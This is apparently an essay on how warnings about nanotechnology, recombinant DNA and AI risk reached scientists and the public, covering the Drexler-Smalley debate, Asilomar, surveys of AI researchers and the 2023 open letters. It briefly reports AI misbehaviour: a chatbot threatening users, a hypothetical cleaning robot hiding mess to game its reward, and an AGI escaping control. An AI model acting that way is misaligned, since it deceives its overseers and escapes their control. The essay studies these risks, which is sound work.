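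The final act authorised nearly $3.7 billion for research, as Semiconductor Digest's *U.S. House sends nanotechnology bill to Bush for expected signature* (2003) reported. But it replaced the study of molecular manufacturing with one of "molecular self-assembly", in which some molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them. Chemists were already doing this, so no study was needed to show that it was possible. The act kept a separate study of safeguards that still covered self-replicating machines, so Congress had asked how to control these machines but not whether anyone could build them.

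Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field. Its president mocked the accusation as a fantasy of bloggers and "denizens of their mom's basements". But according to The New Atlantis, another Alliance official had already told a reporter that it had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. This is the clearest evidence that people in the funded field wanted to avoid association with Drexler, not just to disagree with him. If they had been sure he was wrong, an independent study would have been an easy way to prove it. They may also have feared that any official study would make the idea look respectable.

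### The exchange with Smalley

Smalley had published his objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that an assembler that controlled every atom in a reaction would need several "fingers" in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. The fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

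Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. That December, the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003). Drexler said that none of his designs had or needed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours, and let them react. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, also work without fingers.

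Smalley answered that enzymes need water, so a machine that used them could make the materials of living things but not steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant something that worked like an enzyme without water, Smalley said, he was relying on a vast area of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler then moved from biology to engineering. His factories would contain conveyors and computers, but no living cells and "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Holding two molecules in the right alignment would speed up the intended reaction and keep other molecules away. If a reaction gave the wrong product, an engineer could choose different ingredients. He referred readers to the calculations in *Nanosystems*.

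This did not satisfy Smalley. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually not the intended one, because that requires all the atoms involved to move along a particular path. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He suspected that a robot arm could reliably perform very few reactions.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley also overstated how much enzymes depend on water. But his question about which reactions would work was fair, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that took molecular manufacturing seriously, concluded that Smalley had failed to show why it could not work (KurzweilAI, *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate*, 2003). Even if that is right,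 it does not show that molecular manufacturing could work.

Smalley ended by describing a recent talk to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, hundreds of whom had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Nearly half of the 30 best essays assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and he found most of the writers deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty essays by keen pupils are weak evidence of what the public feared, and the pupils may have got the idea from *Prey* rather than from Drexler's book, which came out before they were born.

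Each man accused the other of endangering the field. Smalley thought talk of nanobots would reduce public support for it, while Drexler warned that false assurances that they were impossible would eventually expose researchers to a "destructive backlash".

### The 2006 review and Drexler's retreat

The study Congress had ordered appeared in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found that self-assembly works for materials and simple devices but has no way to correct mistakes, so errors accumulate as the number of parts grows. If one part in 10,000 goes wrong, about 90% of objects with 1,000 parts will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 objects with 100,000 parts will be.

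The committee then chose to consider the wider question that the lobbyists had tried to remove. It found molecular manufacturing hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. The arguments used accepted science, but researchers could not reliably predict the speed, error rate and efficiency of such machines. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

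According to the committee, most scientists and engineers in the field thought it was too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do. The committee neither endorsed Drexler's ideas, as he had wanted, nor refuted them, as Smalley claimed to have done. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed the review as a call for experiments, but no large federal programme to build assemblers followed.

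By then, Drexler had backed away from the grey goo scenario. In a 2004 paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need a machine that could move around and copy itself, so an accidental runaway was unlikely, although somebody might build such a machine deliberately. They thought the greater danger was that people would use the technology to make weapons. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", but it had been in print for 18 years and he could not stop novelists and journalists from using it.

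### Does information calm people down?

People who knew something about nanotechnology tended to like it. Many in the field therefore hoped that support would grow as more people learned about it, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this hypothesis in an experiment, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009 as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*.

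An earlier working paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, gives the details. In December 2006 they surveyed about 1,850 American adults online. About 1,500 read only a neutral two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatment and cheaper energy, and another on possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible spying devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

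The researchers also measured people's values. Hierarchical individualists favour free markets and accept differences of rank, while egalitarian communitarians want more equality and think society should look after its members. The table gives the average answers.

| | Definition only | Definition and balanced information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
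| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |

The information did not change the overall average, but it moved the two cultural groups in opposite directions. The researchers call this cultural cognition, meaning that people fit their beliefs about a risk to their values. For example, people who distrust big business find it easier to believe that a new industrial product is dangerous than people who admire business do.

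In the group that read only the definition, more than 80% of those who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology thought the benefits were greater, against 47% of everyone else. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan attributes the gap to technology enthusiasts hearing about new technologies first. For anyone using Cotton-Barratt's two scales, this means that when awareness is low, the inclination of people who have heard of an idea is a poor guide to how everyone else will react, because they are unusually likely to favour it.

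The effects were small, however. The gap between the two cultural groups went from 0.08 points in one direction to 0.24 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 4. With 350 informed people and four cultural types, each type had fewer than 90 members on average. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant effect in the direction they predicted. Even with these tests, the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not significant.

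Two further experiments, summarised in Kahan and Rejeski's *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (2009), suggest that the messenger matters. People tended to side with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, whatever that expert said about nanotechnology. When they saw experts with values like their own on both sides, people's views moved closer together. Reassuring messages sometimes backfired. Telling people that nanotechnology could deal with arsenic in groundwater or a biological attack made them think nanotechnology itself was riskier, apparently because the message had frightened them.

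Kahan and his colleagues feared that nanotechnology might become as divisive as nuclear power, but it did not. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported that better-educated Americans were more politically divided over climate change than less-educated ones, but found little evidence of political or religious division over nanotechnology. Other research also casts doubt on the idea that information usually makes people more divided. In three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, published in 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found that people generally moved towards the evidence they read, even when it went against their existing views.

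Information doesn't reliably settle disputes, but it doesn't usually make them worse. Climate change became a partisan issue after politicians and companies spent years taking sides. But nobody organised American voters for or against nanotechnology, and most people never had a reason to think about it.

### Chemistry or publicity?

The simplest explanation for Drexler's rejection is that chemists thought his ideas were wrong, or at least undemonstrated. He had no working assembler, and the 2006 committee found that even his computer models did not show how to build the parts. His reputation among scientists was already poor by the early 1990s, long before Joy's essay or *Prey*, so the fear of grey goo can't have caused the original rejection. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would help overcome poverty and disease by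 the 2020s, but there is still no general-purpose assembler. Chemists can take this as proof that they were right, though Drexler's supporters can reply that hardly anyone funded the work.

But technical doubts only gave chemists a reason to ignore Drexler, not to lobby against a study of his ideas. The 2006 committee's "too early to tell" was also much milder than Smalley's insistence that assemblers could never exist. Publicity probably helped turn a doubtful research proposal into one that funded scientists felt they had to denounce. The history fits Muehlhauser's suspicion that early popular outreach stunted the field, but it can't show how chemists would have treated Drexler if he had sought less publicity, or whether they would have heard of him at all.

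Part of Drexler's programme has succeeded under other names. Designing new proteins, the first step he suggested in 1981, is now an established science, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Protein designers could show molecules they had made, without having to persuade anyone that assemblers were possible.

The public backlash that Smalley feared hardly happened. In Kahan's survey, more than three years after the newspaper stories about Prince Charles, 81% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and more of them expected benefits than risks. Congress had already authorised the money despite knowing about grey goo. The first local rules, which Berkeley, California, adopted in December 2006, made companies report how they handled nanoparticles and did not concern nanobots. Scientists' firm dismissal of nanobots probably doesn't explain why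 the public stayed calm, because people who had barely heard of nanotechnology probably hadn't heard the dismissals either.

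## AI risk from 2000 to 2017: persuading researchers before the public

Drexler warned about the dangers of his own proposal, but most chemists dismissed both the proposal and the warning. People who worried about AI hoped to have more success persuading computer scientists. They often cited the example of biologists in the 1970s, who noticed a possible danger in their own work, stopped the experiments and wrote safety rules before anyone forced them to.

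### Biologists write their own rules

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, made some in the early 1970s with DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, feared that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg put the work on hold because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had developed a much easier method, so many more laboratories could do such experiments.

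On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers to stop certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules.

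In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued federal guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Congress never passed a law regulating the research. The NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, after experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

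Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, argued that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the issue themselves, even though this set back their own research somewhat. It also helped that journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants and could report the arguments.

Katja Grace checked this story for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on AI risk. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that it was broadly true but too flattering to the scientists. Many of them wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders, and a lawyer's talk about their liability for accidents frightened them into agreeing on rules. They also tended to think that their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own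 work.

It is also hard to say whether the rules would have worked, because the danger turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the problem if the organisms caused a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if a single outbreak would destroy civilisation.

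### Cambridge wants a say

In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a newspaper that Harvard University planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. He called a public hearing for 23 June. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations. Residents outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation".

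At the hearing, people asked the scientists whether the risk was zero, and the scientists' answers about probabilities reassured no one, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Vellucci warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory. He wanted a two-year ban on the research, according to *From Controversy to Cure*, but the council agreed to three months and later added three more.

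The council also appointed a board of residents, none of whom had done biological research. Among them were a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk from a typewriter ribbon company. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules adapted from the NIH's. The council passed their recommendation into law in February 1977. *DNA Is Here to Stay*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance. Eight other cities and two states passed laws on DNA research.

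The dispute had causes besides Asilomar. Vellucci loathed Harvard, and the Vietnam War and Watergate had damaged trust in institutions generally. But reporting on the scientists' deliberations clearly hadn't satisfied people who wanted a vote. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, admired the scientists' voluntary pause but recalled that many people took it as an admission of guilt. Once residents had a real say, they reached almost the same conclusion as the experts, and the process delayed the researchers by about six months.

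Such self-restraint seems uncommon. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that somewhat resembled AI development. Scientists or companies were more likely to restrain themselves when the risk was salient, the field was small, the government seemed ready to intervene, and respected scientists and journals supported the effort. Almost none of these conditions applied to AI in 2000.

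### The Singularity Institute and its followers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 20 and had no degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with two donors. The institute was named after the singularity, the idea that machines able to improve themselves would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky first wanted to bring this about as quickly as possible. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless its makers gave it the right goals, and he began working on how they could do so. The institute changed its name to MIRI in 2013.

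The institute found its supporters mainly online. From 2006 it also held public conferences called Singularity Summits. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website about clearer thinking that introduced many programmers and students to his views on AI. The institute did much less to reach computer science professors, publishing most of its early work on its own website and on blogs rather than in the journals and conference proceedings they read.

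AI researchers had understandable reasons to ignore AI risk. Their field had twice lost much of its funding after promising too much, so talk of superhuman machines was embarrassing. They also knew how little their programs could do. In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) wrote that, having toiled for months over an AI algorithm, he was "not remotely worried" about the singularity. Researchers who did worry had no obvious way to act, because the arguments concerned machines that did not exist and suggested few experiments.

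Yudkowsky's reputation outside the field was no better. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* cited him and a scientist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus as examples of smart people with preposterous beliefs.

A few senior researchers took an interest anyway. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), organised a panel on the long-term future of AI with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel met at Asilomar, a venue chosen to recall the 1975 conference there on recombinant DNA. Most members were sceptical that AI would suddenly advance very quickly or that people would lose control of it on a large scale, but they recommended more research on keeping AI systems predictable.

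### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The best record of how the institute's followers came across to an AI developer is a blog post by Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute had helped to fund his software project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research at the institute. He was also a transhumanist who agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity. But when he wrote about OpenCog in 2010, many readers told him they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

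Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, defined the idea as the claim that building advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people. Human values are complicated and fragile, so a machine with nearly the right values might still behave terribly. Once machines reached a certain level, they would improve themselves too fast for anyone to stop them. Unless someone had proved such a machine safe beforehand, it would probably not respect people's right to exist.

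Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible but doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed a great deal over history. He expected progress towards human-level machines to be gradual, which would give people time to learn. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, since nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He proposed instead to build simple systems, study how they behaved, and only then decide whether to continue or pause.

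Goertzel admitted that this plan would be reckless if the Scary Idea were true, because one of the early systems might escape. His complaint about the missing argument seems fair for 2010. AI developers did build weaker systems first, and safety researchers learned much of what they know by studying them, though this doesn't tell us whether the later systems will be safe.

The post also shows the harm that supporters can do. Goertzel thought whoever wrote the Holocaust comment probably had no direct connection with the institute, but he still associated such comments with its ideas. He was glad that only a small group of futurists believed the Scary Idea. The institute's leaders became more diplomatic. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) by listing points he and Goertzel agreed on.

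### Bostrom's book and two famous names

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. It set out at length the kind of argument that Goertzel had been unable to find, and Bostrom was an Oxford professor. He told Fitch that he had three aims: to get the idea that AI could threaten human survival taken seriously, to divide the problem into smaller ones that researchers could work on, and to give readers a more realistic picture of humanity's future.

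Bostrom said he had no real target audience in mind for the book and wrote it roughly for an earlier version of himself. One of his aims was to attract attention to the subject, and by the time of the interview, a couple of years later, he thought he had achieved this. He said the challenge now was to channel people's concern constructively and recruit very good researchers.

Famous people outside AI research spread the warning in blunter language. In August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that "we are summoning the demon". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Newspapers around the world quoted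 both men.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and several others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce large risks from technology. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the institute brought about 80 people to a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind helped to organise the meeting, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also came.

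The Puerto Rico organisers were stricter with the press than Berg had been. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that they kept the media out and forbade participants to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly. *Slides online from The Future of AI* noted that they did not announce the meeting until it was over. Berg had wanted reporters in the room so that the public would trust the result, but the Puerto Rico organisers first had to get AI researchers to discuss the subject at all. Few would have talked freely about human extinction in front of a journalist who might quote them in a sensational story about killer robots.

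The programme also introduced the subject gently. It opened with talks on law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI and its long-term future. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came at the end of the second full day. Participants had two hours free after lunch on both days, with informal discussions on the beach.

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which did not mention extinction or losing control of AI. The signatories wrote that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that it was important to find out how to gain such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They wanted more research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", an aim that an AI researcher would find hard to dispute.

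The letter's mild wording attracted people who otherwise disagreed. Yudkowsky and Goertzel signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. More than 70 researchers had signed by the first day, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and over 8,000 people eventually did. The AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter that December, so AI researchers could read it in a publication they already trusted.

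But a signature on such a letter is weak evidence that the signatory feared a catastrophe. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed the letter but argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016 that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity. He had asked AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% thought it was more than 25 years away and 25% thought it would never come. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

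On 15 January, Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Conn (2015) reported in *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of the year, that nearly 300 teams applied and that 37 received about $7 million in the first round, some of it from Open Philanthropy. The applications are better evidence than the signatures that researchers were willing to act, though academics also adapt their interests to the available funding.

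Conn recalled that relatively few AI researchers had thought about safety before the meeting, and that by the end essentially everyone there had signed the letter. She worked for the organisers, who had chosen whom to invite, so we can't infer from this how the rest of the field felt.

### Terminators, Mars and the Luddites

Press coverage was less restrained than the letter. BBC News reported it under the headline "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the signatories had made no such pledge and had asked for more research. Many articles about AI risk carried a picture of the armed robot from the *Terminator* films. Tegmark complained in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that such pictures suggested people should fear robots that become conscious and evil, when the actual worry was a very competent machine with the wrong goals. AI researchers also disliked the pictures because they made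 a serious field look like science fiction.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply in March 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He did not rule out dangerous machines in the far future, but he thought nobody could do useful work on them yet and that talking about them distracted people from nearer problems such as lost jobs. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. The two men really disagreed about how soon dangerous machines would arrive and how long the preparations would take.

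The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, mocked warnings about AI. In January 2016 it announced that a public vote had given its 2015 Luddite award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines, to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. It singled out Hawking and Musk, who had helped found the AI company OpenAI a month earlier. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, feared that their warnings would turn the public and politicians against AI research. There is no sign that this happened, since investment in AI kept growing quickly.

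### Messages for AI researchers

Seth Baum, who runs a small think tank on global catastrophes, criticised warnings of this kind from a more sympathetic position. In *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he distinguished two ways to get researchers to design safer AI. Extrinsic measures, such as regulations and grant conditions, push them to do it whether or not they want to, while intrinsic measures make them want to. Baum thought people concerned about AI had concentrated on extrinsic measures and neglected the social psychology of the researchers they hoped to influence.

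Baum argued that rules and researchers' attitudes interact. Researchers who resent a rule will look for ways around it, while those who share its purpose may help enforce it. Messages can also provoke resistance. Most AI researchers think their work does good, so when someone tells them it may kill everyone, they find it easier to decide that the critic is ignorant than to accept something painful about themselves. He therefore advised advocates to use messengers whom researchers respect and to present safety as part of doing the job well.

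Baum was particularly wary of stigma. Making dangerous AI shameful may discourage some people from building it, but the stigma can easily spread to the whole profession and turn potential allies into opponents. Campaigners against landmines could accept that risk because they did not need the manufacturers' help. People worried about AI needed AI researchers to solve the technical problem of making it safe, so they had much more to lose by driving them away.

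Baum relies mostly on research about other groups, and he did not test any messages on AI researchers. His argument also assumes that researchers can change course if they want to. A researcher whose employer is racing a competitor may agree with the safety arguments and still have to release the product on time. In that case, an extrinsic measure such as a law may be the only thing that helps.

The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out in June 2016, is a good example of the approach Baum recommended. Its authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents in machine learning and said that one could discuss them without bringing up extreme scenarios. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

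- The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to cross the room.
- If its makers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or close its eyes.
- Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn the right behaviour from occasional feedback.
- It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- What it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

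The authors suggested experiments on each of these problems, so a doctoral student could start on one without holding any view about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had raised some of the same problems years earlier, but the paper described them in terms that machine learning researchers used, and those researchers already took its authors seriously. It became one of the most cited papers on AI safety.

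By January 2017 some AI researchers were ready to be more explicit about the risks. The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting, this time at Asilomar, and published 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants had supported. One called for planning to reduce "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI, words the organisers had kept out of the 2015 letter.

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) object to how the principles were developed. The meeting was open only to invited guests, many of whom stood to profit from AI, and they decided among themselves which dangers mattered. The public could then accept the principles or ignore them. The protesters in Cambridge had made much the same complaint in 1976. Blue and Hogan also find many of the principles too vague to apply, which probably helps explain why so many people could agree on them. By 2023 the institute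 was seeking attention from everyone, and it quoted the principles in an open letter that called for a pause in AI development.

### Did celebrities or colleagues persuade the experts?

Quiet persuasion probably did more than publicity to get researchers to sign the letter. Horvitz and Selman had been discussing AI risk with colleagues since 2008, and Russell could explain it to people who had learned AI from his textbook. Hawking's and Musk's remarks seem to have irritated many researchers, and Ng's joke was partly a response to that kind of talk. But Musk paid for most of the first grants, and the letter would have received much less coverage without his and Hawking's names on it. Musk also attended the Puerto Rico meeting, so it is hard to separate the effect of quiet persuasion from that of having a famous supporter.

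Progress in AI itself may have mattered more than either. In 2012 a deep learning program beat its rivals by a wide margin in a well-known contest to recognise objects in photographs. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years before most experts expected. These results would have made it easier for researchers to imagine much more capable machines, whether or not they had read Bostrom.

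Persuading the experts also had a downside for people who feared a race to build AGI. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher, both attended the Puerto Rico meeting, and in December 2015 they helped found OpenAI, which became one of the leading competitors in that race.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out. Only 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers replied, and on average they gave an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. The sample is small, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but their answers suggest that some leading researchers took the danger seriously before any celebrity spoke about it.

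Grace and her colleagues later ran larger surveys of people who had published at major AI conferences. They asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction), and how much society should prioritise AI safety research.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Wanted safety research to have a higher priority |
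| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% |

The typical estimate of the danger did not change in seven years, but support for safety research rose a lot. Almost all of that rise had happened by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so public campaigning can't have caused most of it. Better AI and growing contact with safety researchers are more likely explanations, though the survey results don't separate their effects. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences than the earlier ones, so the samples don't match exactly.

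The newest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression. It analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. In response to an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI, about 3% named threats to human survival and 4% named alignment and control (whether AI will do what people want). The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier poll.

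O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Respondents had to estimate the probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, and the organisation behind the survey focuses on such risks. The critics say this hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their opinions vary, and stops them from describing the problem in another way.

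There is good evidence that the wording of a question affects researchers' forecasts. In the 2016 survey, researchers who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median answer of 45 years. Those who were asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a median of 122 years, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. People who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects, so the 5% figure is better evidence of what they think than of how large the danger is.

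However, the 3% figure is just as easy to misread. Only 7% of respondents chose jobs as their greatest worry, but that doesn't mean the other 93% don't care about unemployment. A researcher can consistently believe that there is a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Fewer than one in twenty of the researchers invited were included in the results, and about three-quarters of those worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. It also closed two years before more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for an option to slow down, in July 2026.

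## The AI warnings of 2023 to 2025: open letters, a book and the political reaction

The Future of Life Institute had kept reporters out of its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, but by March 2023 it wanted as much coverage as it could get. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT four months earlier, and by one estimate 100 million people were using it within two months. In February Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and users published conversations in which it threatened them or said it loved them. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March.

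### Why many advocates dropped their caution

The new systems weakened most of the old reasons for keeping quiet. Advocates had feared that talking about powerful AI would tempt people to build it, but the large technology companies were now racing to build it anyway. Advocates had also lacked a policy to propose, but now that only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, a government could at least identify whom to regulate. And listeners no longer had to imagine a capable machine. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* mentions the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who still denied that chatbots were truly intelligent but grew more worried after seeing how hastily companies released them.

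MIRI changed course more sharply than most, putting policy and communications ahead of research. In a strategy update in early 2024, it explained that its leaders had lost most of their hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. They had also found the public and politicians more receptive than they expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

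Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the update. She wanted to give regulators, government scientists and company leaders stronger technical evidence, and expected more from a consensus among researchers than from new laws in the next one to three years. People who thought dangerous AI was decades away had another reason to be cautious, because they had time to persuade experts slowly and more to lose from a false alarm.

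### Three warnings in one spring

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that companies and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter raised fears about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people and the loss of control of civilisation, so people with different worries could sign it. A footnote listed human cloning and inherited genetic changes among the technologies that society had already paused. Those were much easier to pause than AI, because hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, while millions were already using ChatGPT.

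Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Bengio and Russell also signed, and the total had reached 27,565 by 5 May. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Somebody had shared it on social media too early, and pranksters had added false names. The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar meeting as a precedent. But Berg and his colleagues had stopped their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking others to stop, and Musk had incorporated an AI company of his own the month the letter launched.

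No leading company paused because of the letter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail.

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In a TIME article published on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He argued that countries should track every specialised chip sold and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a state outside the agreement built a large computing cluster. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

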